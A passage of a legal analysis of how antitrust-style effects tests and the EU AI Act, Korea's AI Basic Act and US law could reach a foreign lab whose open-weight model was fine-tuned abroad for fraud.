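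The Supreme Court ruled for the vitamin companies. Justice Stephen Breyer's opinion held that the Act's general exclusion covers trade wholly between foreigners as well as American exports, so the foreign buyers had to satisfy the Act's conditions. Breyer interpreted the Act in light of comity, the restraint that courts show out of regard for other countries' laws. He considered it reasonable to apply American law to foreign conduct to redress harm to Americans. But where the harm was suffered abroad and did not depend on the American harm, he asked why American law should displace what Canada, Britain or Japan had decided about protecting its own customers.

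Countries differ over remedies as well as prohibitions, so American law could displace other countries' rules even if, as the companies' opponents could argue, nearly every country forbids price-fixing. According to Mondaq's *The United States Supreme Court Limits the International Application*, the Court thought that triple damages could themselves interfere with how other countries regulate their economies. The Court added that Congress had passed the Act to narrow American antitrust law.

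Breyer declined to have judges weigh the foreign interests in each case because he thought that approach "too complex to prove workable", as Transnational Litigation Blog recounts. He instead adopted a rule that the domestic effect must give rise to the plaintiff's own claim, and that a claim resting solely on independent foreign harm falls outside the Sherman Act.

The buyers still had one argument, because the Court had only assumed that the two kinds of harm were independent. They said the cartel could not have kept prices high abroad without also keeping them high in the United States. Suppose vitamins would cost $20 a kilo under competition, the cartel charges $30 in Ecuador, and shipping from the United States costs $2. If the American price stayed at $20, a trader could buy there and sell in Ecuador for $22, and the cartel would lose its customers there. To protect its price in Ecuador,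 the cartel would have to charge at least $28 in the United States.

The Supreme Court sent this argument back to the appeals court, which rejected it. In *Empagran SA, et al v. F Hoffman-Laroche, et al* (2005), Judge Henderson, who had dissented the first time, accepted that the foreign buyers might well have paid less if American prices had not been high. But she held that this was not enough, because "gives rise to" requires proximate cause. The foreign buyers lost money because the cartel overcharged them abroad, and the American overcharge had only helped to make that possible. It did not matter whether the cartel's members had foreseen the connection or had intended to manipulate American trade.

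Henderson contrasted an earlier case in which a radio station in the British Virgin Islands sued a competitor that had allegedly misled advertisers about how far its signal carried. American businesses overpaid to advertise on the competitor's station and did not buy airtime from the plaintiff, which lost money as a result. The claim could proceed because the harm to Americans was the means by which the foreign plaintiff was harmed.

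Three other appeals courts have also required proximate cause. This requirement decided the Lotes case. Lotes's exit from the market might one day raise prices for American computer buyers, but Lotes suffered its loss first, so those higher prices could not have caused it. Lotes also argued that its competitors had accepted American antitrust law by signing a USB standard agreement that contained a New York law clause and a promise to obey applicable law. The court replied that such clauses only restate existing duties. A promise in a model's licence to obey applicable law would presumably not widen a statute's reach either.

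The buyers who brought Empagran came from Ukraine, Ecuador and Panama, according to a Transnational Litigation Blog discussion of a critique by the legal scholar Ralf Michaels. None came from the three countries Breyer mentioned. Michaels argues that the decision therefore did less to respect foreign regulators than to protect companies in rich countries from customers in poorer ones. The objection is serious because a buyer whose own state cannot pursue a foreign cartel gains nothing from American restraint. In Minn-Chem, Wood worried instead about American buyers. Canada and Russia profited from the potash exports, so if American law did not protect those buyers, probably nobody would.

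If State E applied the same rule to the invented case, it would count only the €4 million that its own residents lost. The other €46 million would be left to the states where the other victims live, even though the same operator caused all the losses.

### The European test

The EU's version, qualified effects, comes from a merger case. In 1995 Gencor, a South African company, and Lonrho, a British one, planned to combine their platinum mines in South Africa. The South African competition authority did not object, but the European Commission prohibited the deal in 1996 because it found that the merged firm and its largest competitor would together dominate the world market. Gencor argued that Europe had no authority over mines in South Africa.

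The Court of First Instance, now called the General Court, upheld the prohibition in *Gencor v Commission* (1999). Both firms sold enough in Europe to come under the Merger Regulation, which does not require a company to have its seat or its production there. The court also held that applying the regulation was consistent with international law if the merger would foreseeably have an immediate and substantial effect in the Community, even if it would affect other parts of the world too.

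The court read "immediate" more broadly than the word suggests. Nobody could show that platinum prices would rise at once, but the court found it enough that the merger would immediately and permanently change the structure of the market, making abuse possible and economically rational. The Ninth Circuit had no such change to consider in LSL, since Hazera had not yet become a competitor in the seed at issue, but its remarks about uncertain developments suggest a stricter test.

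The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, endorsed the qualified effects test in *Intel v Commission* (2017). The Commission had fined Intel €1.06 billion in 2009 for abusing its dominance in computer processors. Part of the case concerned Intel's payments to Lenovo, a Chinese computer maker, to delay and later cancel notebooks with processors from Intel's competitor AMD. Intel argued that the EU had no jurisdiction over this part because it had sold Lenovo its own processors for delivery in China and few of the AMD notebooks would have gone to Europe.

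The Court disagreed, holding that jurisdiction could rest on either implementation inside the EU, the basis of the Wood Pulp judgment, or qualified effects there. Both tests were meant to catch conduct that firms adopt elsewhere but that is liable to affect the EU market. The Commission only had to show probable effects to establish foreseeability. The effect was immediate because Intel's strategy was to keep any Lenovo notebook with an AMD processor off the market, including the European market.

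The Court looked at Intel's conduct as a whole to decide whether its effect was substantial. Europe lost few notebooks, but the payments to Lenovo were part of a wider strategy to keep AMD out. Judging each agreement separately would have divided that strategy artificially, and parts of it might have escaped EU law. The Court still sent the case back because of how the General Court had treated Intel's rebates. The Commission lost on the rebates but fined Intel again in 2023, for the payments alone. In December 2025 the General Court upheld that decision but reduced the fine to about €237 million.

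Under Intel, a foreign transaction with almost no effect in Europe can come under EU law because of what the same firm did in other transactions. In Empagran, by contrast, the foreign buyers could not use a single worldwide conspiracy to connect their purchases to the American ones. The cases are not quite parallel, because the Commission was imposing a fine and the vitamin buyers wanted damages. Intel also does not allow an authority to add together the conduct of unconnected people, such as the lab, the fine-tuner and the operator in the invented case.

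The General Court applied the qualified effects test again in 2022, to airlines that had coordinated cargo surcharges. For flights into Europe, the airlines had sold their services to freight forwarders outside Europe. The forwarders passed the surcharges on, which raised the cost of imported goods, and the court accepted this as a relevant effect. An effect can therefore be immediate in EU law even when another business comes between the conduct and the final customers.

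### Statutes without an effects test

American courts apply the presumption against extraterritoriality to most federal statutes, though they now treat the Sherman Act as an exception. Under this presumption, a statute covers only domestic matters unless Congress clearly says otherwise. Holmes reasoned in much the same way in American Banana. The current version has two steps, according to Transnational Litigation Blog. A court first looks for a clear indication that the provision applies abroad, in its text or in its context, history and structure. If there is none, the court identifies the provision's "focus", meaning what it regulates or protects, and decides whether the case involves a domestic application of the provision.

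In *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), Australian investors who had bought shares in an Australian bank on an Australian exchange claimed that managers at the bank's mortgage company in Florida had fraudulently inflated the share price. For decades, lower courts had applied American securities law where significant conduct or substantial effects occurred in the United States. The Supreme Court rejected that approach because it was not in the statute. The Court held that the focus of the antifraud provision was the purchase or sale of securities, so it applied only to transactions in the United States, wherever the fraud took place.

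*RJR Nabisco v. European Community* (2016) shows that a statute can apply abroad even without a general clause to that effect. The European Community accused an American tobacco company of helping to launder drug money. The Supreme Court held that the racketeering statute covers foreign conduct to the extent that the crimes it lists do, because Congress had clearly applied some of those crimes abroad. But private plaintiffs also had to show an injury to their business or property in the United States, and the Community had given up any claim for such injuries.

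*Abitron Austria v. Hetronic International* (2023) is the most revealing case for open weights. Hetronic, an American firm, makes radio remote controls for heavy machinery. Its former distributors in Europe put its trademarks on their own products and sold nearly all of them outside the United States. All nine justices agreed that the trademark provisions did not clearly apply abroad, but they split five to four over what counts as a domestic application. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the minority, would have applied the provisions where foreign conduct was likely to confuse consumers in the United States, which is close to an effects test. The majority required infringing use of the mark in commerce inside the United States.

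An American judge is therefore unlikely to read an effects test into a statute that does not state one. Hand did that in 1945 with the general words of the Sherman Act, and his reading survives because later courts accepted it and Congress built on it in 1982. If Congress required developers to test open-weight models before release and did not mention foreign developers, losses in the United States would probably not be enough to bring a lab like the one in State A within the statute. The conduct Congress was regulating, releasing the model, would have to occur in the United States, and the parties would argue over whether a download there counts as a release.

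Other decisions have been less strict. In *Yegiazaryan v. Smagin* (2023), decided a week before *Abitron*, the Court held that a man living in Russia could claim a domestic injury because the defendants had frustrated his attempt to collect a judgment he had won in California. The Court told judges to look at the circumstances of each case. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Extraterritoriality in Flux* (2026) reports a debate over what happens after a statute has passed the first step. Maggie Gardner, one of the blog's editors, finds that lower courts increasingly apply such a statute as broadly as its words allow.

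Gardner's example is a dispute between Motorola and Hytera, a Chinese competitor. Hytera hired Motorola engineers in Malaysia who brought designs for two-way radios with them, and it sold radios based on those designs worldwide. The federal trade secrets statute covers foreign conduct if the defendant committed an act in furtherance of the offence in the United States. The Seventh Circuit held that showing the radios at American trade shows was enough, so Motorola could recover for sales everywhere. The award exceeded $540 million. The result is hard to reconcile with the caution of Empagran, although it follows from the statute's wording. A legislature that wants to reach foreign releases should therefore say which effects count and whose losses are recoverable.

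American states can set their own rules on extraterritoriality. According to William Dodge's survey in *Extraterritoriality in Flux*, most have no presumption against it, though more have recently adopted one like the federal rule. Dodge thinks states do not need a presumption, since their courts can read a statute naturally and then use choice-of-law rules to defer to a state with a stronger claim. A state AI law might therefore reach a foreign release even if a federal law with the same wording would not.

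### A checklist of the tests

An authority that relies on these precedents can take the questions in this order:

| Question | American federal law | EU competition law |
|---|---|---|
| Does the statute cover conduct abroad? | Look for a clear indication from Congress. Without one, the conduct relevant to the statute's focus must occur in the United States. | Yes, if a firm implements the conduct in the EU or it has qualified effects there. |
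| Did the firm sell into the territory? | In antitrust law, import trade needs no further showing under the 1982 Act, only an intended and substantial effect. | Selling there on the agreed terms is implementation, which is enough without qualified effects. |
| Was the effect foreseeable? | The 1982 Act requires an effect that a reasonable observer could foresee. | Probable effects are enough. |
| How close is the link between conduct and effect? | The Ninth Circuit requires an immediate consequence. The Second and Seventh Circuits require a reasonably proximate cause. | The effect must be immediate, but a lasting change in the market can qualify before prices rise. |
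| How large is the effect? | It must be substantial. The courts have set no fixed minimum. | It must be substantial, and the authority views one firm's conduct as a whole. |
| Did the domestic effect cause this claimant's loss? | It must be the proximate cause. Harm abroad that is independent of it does not count. | The Commission needs no injured claimant to impose a fine. It must show the effect on the EU market. |

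## Finding a statute that covers the release

International law may allow State E to regulate a foreign release, but its regulator can act only under a domestic statute. The statute must impose a duty on the person the regulator wants to pursue and must apply to people abroad. A competition law with an effects clause will not cover the release, because giving away weights does not ordinarily restrain competition. An AI law is more likely to cover it, and the AI laws now in force connect a foreign developer to their territory in three ways.

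### Supply, output and effects

Article 2 of the EU AI Act contains two of these links. Article 2(1)(a) covers anyone who places an AI system or a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, even from outside the EU. Article 2(1)(c) covers people abroad who supply or use an AI system whose output "is used in the Union". South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, has the third. Article 4 applies the Act to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea, and its wording is close to what Korea added to its competition law in 2004.

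| Link to the territory | What the authority must show | Whom it could reach in the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Supply (EU, Article 2(1)(a)) | The developer supplied the model or system for distribution or use on the market there | The lab, because of the 40,000 downloads |
| Output (EU, Article 2(1)(c)) | Somebody uses the output of an AI system there | The operator, and the fine-tuner if it published a complete system |
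| Effects (Korea, Article 4) | Conduct abroad affects the market or users there | Possibly anyone in the chain, depending on how close the effect must be |

Suppose first that State E has a law worded like the EU's. That law covers the lab because the lab supplied its model there, whether or not anybody in State E lost money. The regulator therefore does not have to connect the lab to the fraud, but it can enforce only the lab's duties as a supplier, such as testing and documentation. It cannot use those duties to recover the €4 million.

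The output link, by contrast, covers the fraud but leaves out the lab. Article 2(1)(c) mentions AI systems, not models, and the lab published a model. The Act's preamble gives the example of an EU company that hires a firm abroad to do a job with a high-risk system and send back the results. Without Article 2(1)(c), companies could avoid the Act by moving such systems out of the EU. The preamble also describes the output as "intended" for use in the Union. The lab had no such intention. An operator in State D who sends fraudulent messages to people in State E does, though a defence lawyer might argue that a victim who merely reads a message does not "use" it.

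Korea's clause looks the broadest because it does not require the effect to be direct or substantial, but Korean judges may narrow it. In a 2014 case about airlines' cargo surcharges, the country's Supreme Court held that the similar clause in competition law covers only direct, substantial and reasonably foreseeable effects. The AI Basic Act also defines a user as someone who receives an AI product or service, and has a separate term for people whose life, safety or basic rights such a product seriously affects. Of these two groups, Article 4 mentions only users. The people who downloaded the lab's model might count as users, but the 2,000 victims of the fraud probably would not, so a regulator would have to argue that the fraud affected the market.

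A scope clause is also useless without a duty that applies to the lab. Korea's safety duties for the most powerful systems start at 10^26 operations, more than three times what the lab used. If State E had copied the Korean Act, its regulator might establish that the Act covered the lab but find no breach.

### When an upload counts as supply

The EU's rules on models bind a "provider", meaning whoever develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name. Placing on the market means the first supply of the model for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. Both terms come from EU product law, which was developed for physical goods, so applying them to a file on a public website takes some interpretation.

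The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) provide that interpretation. The Commission bases its enforcement on them, but they do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update, gives 2026 dates for the guidelines but describes the same main threshold.

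In the Commission's view, a developer places a model on the market by uploading it for the first time to a public repository for direct download on the EU market. The uploader is the provider even if another company runs the repository. The provider would therefore be the lab in State A, not the repository in State B whose servers deliver the files.

The lab could still dispute that it supplied the EU market. The Commission refers to the Blue Guide, its handbook on product rules, for general guidance on what counts as placing a product on the market. The handbook treats an online offer as made in the EU if the seller targets buyers there, and a download page open to the whole world does not obviously target anyone in particular. But the Commission's own example of a repository requires neither targeting nor a minimum number of downloads. A lab that left its files open to State E and served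 them 40,000 times would have the weaker case.

A developer could also argue in its defence that it did not release the model "in the course of a commercial activity". A company that gives away a model to attract customers for its other services is presumably acting commercially, but a student who uploads a fine-tune for fun may not be. The Commission took some account of this when it chose its thresholds, disregarding models that universities and research non-profits had trained purely for research because it thought them unrepresentative of what the Act should cover.

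The model must also be general-purpose. The European Commission presumes that a model is general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 operations and can generate language, or images or video from text. The presumption does not hold if the model can perform only a narrow task. For example, the rules do not cover a model trained with 10^24 operations that only transcribes speech. The lab's model was trained with 300 times the threshold number of operations, and a model that can be adapted to write fraudulent messages evidently generates language.

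The Act can apply to a developer even if nobody in the EU downloads its model. Suppose a software company in State D builds the lab's model into a customer-service program and sells the program in the EU. The Commission treats the model as placed on the EU market from that moment, and the lab as its provider. This is not very surprising for a developer that sells access to its model, since it has a contract with the software company and can ask where the product will go. The developer of an open-weight model has no such contract, so a company it has never heard of can bring it under EU law. In the Wood Pulp case, by contrast, the producers themselves sold to European buyers.

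The operator's fraud would not bring the lab under this rule, because the operator ran its system in State D for its own purposes and did not supply it to anyone in State E. The regulator would have to rely on the 40,000 downloads instead.

If State E is in the EU, its own regulator cannot enforce these duties, because only the Commission, through its AI Office, may enforce the rules on general-purpose models. National authorities supervise most AI systems, so the regulator would have to pass the case against the lab to the Commission but could keep the case against the operator. Providers of models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

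### Licences that leave out the EU

The European Commission accepts that a developer can avoid responsibility for other people's products by ruling out, "in a clear and unequivocal way", distribution and use of its model on the EU market, including its integration into systems meant for the EU. If a company nevertheless builds the model into a product and sells it there, that company becomes the provider of both the model and the product.

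Meta's terms for Llama 4, the family of models it released in April 2025, do not seem to meet this test, because the Commission's rule requires Meta to exclude the EU market and the terms exclude only some licensees. They withhold the licence to Meta's multimodal models, including both released that month, from individuals who live in the EU and companies with their principal place of business there. But the exclusion does not apply to end users of products that contain the models, so an American firm can build a chatbot on Llama 4 and offer it in France without breaching the terms.

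Tencent's licence for several of its Hunyuan models comes much closer. It expressly excludes the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea, and forbids using the models or their output outside the permitted territory. If a company in State D put such a model into a program and sold the program in the EU, Tencent could cite an unmistakable exclusion, and the company would be responsible for the model.

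As a provider, that company would have to publish a summary of the model's training content, which it could hardly write for a model somebody else had trained. It would also be breaking Tencent's licence. The lawful course would be to use a different model.

The exclusion rule covers models that a developer first supplies outside the EU and that someone else brings in. The Commission has not expressly extended it to the more common case, in which people in the EU can download the files directly from a public repository. A developer whose licence forbids use in the EU would argue that it never supplied the model "for use" there. A regulator would answer that supply is a question of fact, and that a developer who lets people in Germany download the file has supplied it in Germany. The regulator's reading seems better, because otherwise one sentence in a licence would exempt the main way of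 distributing open weights from the Act. A developer that also blocks downloads from the EU would have a much stronger defence.

A licence that excludes the EU almost certainly does not count as open-source under the Act, since the Commission requires that anyone interested can obtain the model. If the exclusion then fails to keep the model off the EU market, the developer must meet the full set of duties without the relief that open-source developers receive.

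A licence exclusion matters much less under an effects clause like Korea's. Tencent's licence excludes South Korea, but whether the Korean Act applies does not depend on where a developer chose to supply its model. At most, the exclusion might help the developer argue that it could not foresee an effect in South Korea.

### Who answers for a fine-tune

The AI Act does not specify when someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider. According to the European Commission, this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, the Act's term for the large-scale risks of the most advanced models. The Commission's indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

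The lab used 3×10^25 operations, so the threshold is a third of that, 10^25. The fine-tuner in State C used 10^21, one ten-thousandth of the threshold, so it does not become a provider of the model.

Fine-tuners often do not know how much computing the original model took. If they cannot estimate it either, the Commission substitutes a fixed threshold of a third of 10^25 (about 3.3×10^24) for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10^23 (about 3.3×10^22) for any other general-purpose model. The fine-tune used far less computing than the first threshold. It used about 3% of the second, which would have applied if the lab's model had been one without systemic risk.

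For models as large as the lab's, the fallback has the odd result that whether a fine-tuner has duties can depend on what the lab discloses. Someone who modified the lab's model with 5×10^24 operations would not be a provider if the lab had published its training figure, because 5×10^24 is less than 10^25. The same person would be a provider if the lab had kept the figure secret and nobody could estimate it.

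The Commission made the threshold relative because training on the same extra data takes more computing for a larger model. It did not want to treat people who modify small models more strictly than people who modify large ones. The rule's weakness is that computing measures the amount of training but is a poor guide to its purpose. Training on a few thousand fraudulent messages, or a short run that removes a model's refusals, can make a model much more dangerous with a tiny fraction of the computing used to train the original. The Commission concedes that few modifications may meet its criterion at present and calls it primarily forward-looking.

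However, the criterion is only indicative, so the Commission could decide that a small fine-tune had significantly changed a model's systemic risk. That would be easier to argue for a fine-tune that restores knowledge of how to make a pathogen than for one that writes better scam messages, since the lab's original model could presumably write messages already.

If the fine-tuner in State C has no duties as a model provider, part of the responsibility stays with the lab. The European Commission justifies its threshold by saying that an original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such large modifications will change the systemic risk, which implies that the provider should foresee the effects of smaller ones. A lab that publishes weights knows that people will fine-tune them, so its risk assessment should cover the removal of safeguards. The lab must also report serious incidents that its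 model leads to "directly or indirectly". The Act's list of such incidents includes serious harm to property, which might cover a large fraud.

The fine-tuner may still have duties as the provider of an AI system. It would be the provider if it combined the model with an interface and offered the result as a finished program, and the output link could then reach it in State C. Those duties may be slight, because Article 2(12) exempts systems released under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk or fall under the bans in Article 5 or the transparency rules in Article 50, which cover chatbots and AI-generated images, sound, video and text.

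The operator has fewer defenses. Article 5 prohibits the use of an AI system that deceives people into decisions they would not otherwise have made, if this causes them significant harm. An average loss of €2,000 could qualify. State E would still have a simpler case under its ordinary criminal law on fraud.

Nobody in the invented case comes near the threshold. A fine-tuner who did pass it would have duties only for the modification, such as documenting the new training data. If the original model had systemic risk, the European Commission presumes that the modified model does too, and the fine-tuner must notify the Commission and take on the duties for such models.

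### What openness excuses, and the EU representative

Developers of open models are exempt from writing technical documentation for the authorities, preparing information for companies that build on the model, and, if they are outside the EU, appointing a representative there. They must still have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission explains that these two duties still apply because publishing a model's weights reveals little about its training data.

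The licence must let people obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. Research-only licences fail this condition, as do licences that ban redistribution or require large users to get separate permission. The Llama 4 licence requires separate permission for companies with more than 700 million monthly users, so Llama 4 does not qualify even for users Meta has not excluded. Licences may restrict uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, provided the restrictions are proportionate and do not single out particular groups.

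The developer must also publish the weights, the model's architecture and instructions for use, and must not charge for the model in any form. The Commission counts a model as paid for if only the developer hosts it and users must watch advertisements to access it, or if users must hand over personal data, unless the developer needs the data strictly for security. A developer can sell optional support and keep the exemption.

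The exemption from all three duties does not apply to a model with systemic risk. The Act presumes such risk above 10^25 operations, and the lab used three times that. The lab would therefore have to notify the Commission, write the documentation, test the model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks, however permissive its licence.

The lab can contest the presumption. Under the Act, only models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models pose systemic risk, and the European Commission expects that level to rise. A lab whose model was trained with 3×10^25 operations has a fair argument in December 2026, because developers have since trained others with far more. It cannot argue that its safeguards remove the risk. The Commission gives some credit for safeguards as mitigation but does not exempt a lab because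 of them. The lab's duties continue unless and until the Commission tells the lab that it accepts its arguments. A lab that published its weights without notifying anyone would have breached the Act even if it had a winning argument.

The representative matters most to an authority that wants to reach a foreign provider. Under Article 54, a provider outside the EU must appoint a person or company established in the EU as its representative before it places its model on the market. The representative checks that the provider has written the required documentation, keeps a copy for ten years, answers the AI Office's requests, and must resign if the provider breaks the rules. The AI Office can write to the representative instead of the provider. But the representative does not guarantee payment of the provider's fines, and a provider that ignores the Act will probably not appoint one.

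Korea similarly requires large foreign companies to appoint a local representative, based on thresholds such as a million daily users in the country. With 40,000 downloads from State E, the lab would be far below that threshold. The EU rules also exempt foreign developers of smaller open models from appointing a representative, so the AI Office may have no one in the EU to contact.

### The bans that apply since December 2026

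Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has also banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material and systems that generate realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's consent. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added these bans to Article 5. Both bans matter for open image and video models, and the open-source exemption in Article 2(12) does not cover systems that fall under Article 5.

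A provider breaks the ban if it supplies a system intended to make such material. Even without that intention, it breaks the ban if the system's design, training or capabilities make this a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", no significant technical modification is necessary, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. For example, if an image generator whose training data included a lot of pornography undresses the person in a photograph whenever a user asks, the outcome is foreseeable and reproducible, and the provider needs safeguards that reliably prevent it. If one user managed it once after hours of trying, the outcome would be hard to call reproducible.

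The preamble suggests cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, restricting use and detecting abuse. Only the first two affect the weights, so someone who downloads the model can leave out the others. Since people also remove refusals from published models, keeping sexual images out of the training data is probably the developer's safest option.

Providers must also correct misuse that they observe or hear about. The European Parliament and Council add in the preamble that corrections must be reasonable for the system, taking into account how the provider released it, and give open-source releases as an example. They evidently did not expect a developer to retrieve copies from people's computers, but it could still be reasonable to replace the file in the repository and fix the next version.

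The original developer's responsibility for fine-tunes depends on what counts as a "significant technical modification". Suppose the developer removed nude images from its training data and someone else then trained the model on a collection of them. If that training counts as significant, whoever published the altered model as an undressing tool is responsible for what it can do, and the original developer is not. If it does not, the developer may have supplied a banned system. The regulation gives no measure of significance. A cheap training run with a ready-made script looks minor by the standard of the one-third rule, but it takes much more than a clever prompt, and the preamble seems aimed mainly at safeguards that ordinary users can get round.

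The bans cover AI systems, which creates a more basic difficulty for bare weights. The Act's preamble treats a model as a component that needs other parts, such as a user interface, to become a system. Read strictly, a file of weights is not a system, and its developer breaks no ban by uploading it. A regulator could point to the reference to open-source releases and to the words "training" and "architecture" in the test, but those words fit a complete open-source program just as well. Many repositories also include code that runs the model, and sometimes a page where visitors can try it. In those cases the regulator has a much better claim that somebody supplied a system.

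In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites known for this kind of material. They linked 50 members, 46 of them women, to deepfake pornography. For 22 members they found "gateway" pages, which place a link to an undressing tool beside the person's biography or portrait. They recommend extending the regulation to such pages and to the misuse of open-weight models, so they evidently do not think it clearly covers either.

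Foreign operators are easier to reach than foreign developers of weights. Article 2(1)(c) applies to an undressing website in State D that sends its pictures to customers in the EU, because people use the system's output in the Union. The Act does not treat someone as a user of a system, or "deployer", if the use is personal and non-professional. The ban on use therefore does not cover a man who runs a downloaded model at home to make such pictures of a neighbour for himself, and his case is left to ordinary criminal law.

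National authorities and the AI Office share enforcement, and victims can complain to them or go to court, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines about the bans until 8 January 2027. Until the guidelines are final, a developer who publishes an image model cannot be sure whether the ban covers its weights.

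### What American law covers

The United States has no general federal statute that requires developers to test a model before they publish its weights. The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish real or artificial intimate images of people without their consent, and since May 2026 it has required platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Shultz and colleagues contrast this with the EU, which has set platforms no fixed deadline. The Act applies to people who publish the images and platforms that carry them, so it does not cover the model's developer.

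California and New York have passed laws on the most powerful models. California's has been in force since January 2026 and requires developers to publish safety information and report serious incidents. New York's is due to take effect in January 2027. Both apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so neither would cover the lab's model.

The broadest federal provision is in the much older Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive commercial practices. In 2006 Congress extended it to foreign practices that cause, or are likely to cause, "reasonably foreseeable injury within the United States", and that wording overcomes the presumption against extraterritoriality. If State E had such a law, its regulator would have to show that publishing the weights was itself unfair and that the lab could have foreseen the injury to State E's residents. Under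 the American definition, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. The regulator would not have to show that the lab supplied anything in State E.

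## Testing whether a release had a direct, substantial and foreseeable effect

State E's regulator could be applying an existing statute with an effects clause, like South Korea's AI Basic Act or the American Federal Trade Commission Act. Or it could be applying a new AI law, modeled on competition law, that covers conduct abroad with a direct, substantial and reasonably foreseeable effect at home. The two may give similar results, because judges can read those requirements into a shorter clause, as South Korea's Supreme Court did in the airline case. But the drafters of a new law can settle in advance some questions that judges would otherwise have to answer by analogy with cartels.

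The conduct to test is the lab's publication of its weights. The effect has to be the fraud, because as far as anyone knows the 40,000 downloads in State E harmed nobody. The regulator cannot use the downloads to show that the effect was direct and the fraud to show that it was substantial, since the same effect has to meet every part of the test.

### Whether other people's choices break the chain

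The losses depended on the later decisions of the fine-tuner and the operator, and the lab had no dealings with either of them.

The Ninth Circuit requires an immediate consequence, so the regulator would lose on this point there. When the lab published its weights, the fine-tune did not exist and the operator had not chosen a model.

The Second and Seventh Circuits require only a reasonably proximate cause, so the regulator has a credible argument there. A later human decision does not by itself make a cause remote. In Minn-Chem, the court accepted the effect as direct even though sellers had to decide to copy the Chinese price before Americans paid more. The comparison is imperfect, however, because those sellers were making ordinary pricing decisions, while the operator committed a crime.

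Under American accident law, someone else's crime does not excuse a careless person if the risk of that crime is what made the conduct careless. A locksmith who hands a stranger the key to a flat can still be liable if the stranger burgles it. Applied to the lab, this rule makes the answer depend on which duty the lab broke. If State E requires developers to test whether their models are useful for fraud and the lab did not, fraud is the risk that the duty addresses. If the lab only failed to publish a summary of its training data, the fraud is unrelated to the breach.

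Even a developer with a duty of care is not responsible for every misuse. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan imagines a model that makes sending email much more efficient and so helps a criminal spread malware to more computers. He finds it highly implausible that the developer should be liable just for releasing the model. Courts have similarly held that car dealers need not check whether their customers have valid driving licences. But he also says some people in the industry believe developers should never be liable for foreseeable misuse, a view he calls "doctrinally and normatively indefensible". The lab's case is close to the email example because the operator used the model to produce messages.

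In the EU, the effect must be immediate, but the General Court has interpreted that word broadly. In Gencor it was enough that a merger would immediately and permanently change the market and make later abuse rational. The regulator could argue that a release likewise gives fraudsters a cheaper tool immediately and permanently. The comparison is weaker because in Gencor the merged firm and its main competitor were the ones that might later abuse their position, while the lab would never profit from the fraud. The airline judgment does not resolve this difference either, because the freight forwarders who passed on a surcharge were only recovering a cost.

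| Reading of "direct" | State E's best argument | The lab's best argument | Likely result for the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth Circuit: immediate consequence | The weights were usable for fraud from the first day | The loss depended on two later decisions by strangers | Not direct |
| Second and Seventh Circuits: reasonably proximate cause | Fraud is the risk that the testing duty addresses | A general-purpose tool does not become the cause of every crime committed with it | Arguable, and stronger if the lab ignored a known risk |
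| EU: immediate effect | The release permanently changed what fraudsters can do | The lab would not commit or profit from the later abuse | Uncertain |

A new law could avoid this dispute by stating that a third person's foreseeable misuse does not make an effect indirect. The Federal Trade Commission Act already comes close, since its clause on foreign conduct mentions only reasonably foreseeable injury. Such wording would bind State E's courts, but anyone in State A could still dispute that the connection was genuine.

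### How large the effect is

State E has 2% of the downloads and 8% of the losses, and neither percentage is a good measure of the effect.

The download figure for State E would be hard to obtain in a real case. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), which analyses some two million models on Hugging Face, lists the data that the platform publishes about each one. The list includes total downloads but not the countries of the people who downloaded the model. *The ATOM Report* (2026) counted 2.04 billion downloads of open language models by March 2026, six times the figure a year before, but sorts them by the developer's country. A regulator can therefore learn from public sources that Chinese models are popular, but not how popular they are in State E. The repository may have better data, since *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) used internal Hugging Face records, with duplicates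 removed, that are more precise than the public counts. State E would have to ask the repository in State B for equivalent records.

Even an exact download count would show only how many copies reached State E. One person may download the same file many times, and one company may download it once and serve thousands of customers with it. The count also leaves out copies from mirrors. Most importantly, it has no bearing on losses that an operator caused from State D.

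The 8% share has a different weakness. If the operator had defrauded nobody outside State E, the share would be 100%, but the people of State E would be no worse off. The effects test concerns the effect inside the territory, so the €4 million loss matters more than the share. The share is more useful for deciding which of several states has the best claim to act. American and EU courts have set no minimum sum. A loss of €4 million spread over 2,000 people would probably look more substantial in a small country than in a large one.

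The regulator could add up the losses that State E's residents suffered through all fine-tunes of the lab's model, whoever operated them, if it could prove that the losses were connected to the model. Under Intel, the EU's courts look at a firm's conduct as a whole, and here the lab's conduct is a single release that may have supplied many fraudsters.

Competition law measures effects mostly in money, which does not suit every harm that a model might help to cause. Ten deaths from poisoning are a substantial effect even if the financial loss is small. A new law should list the kinds of harm that count as substantial, such as death, serious injury or damage to essential services, and set a minimum sum only for financial loss.

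The test should also cover harm that has not happened yet. According to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, developers (in their model reports) and government AI institutes now treat a major terrorist attack with AI assistance as a credible concern. A regulator that had to wait for the attack would act too late, since nobody can withdraw released weights. The EU test already accepts probable effects, and the American clause covers foreign practices likely to cause injury.

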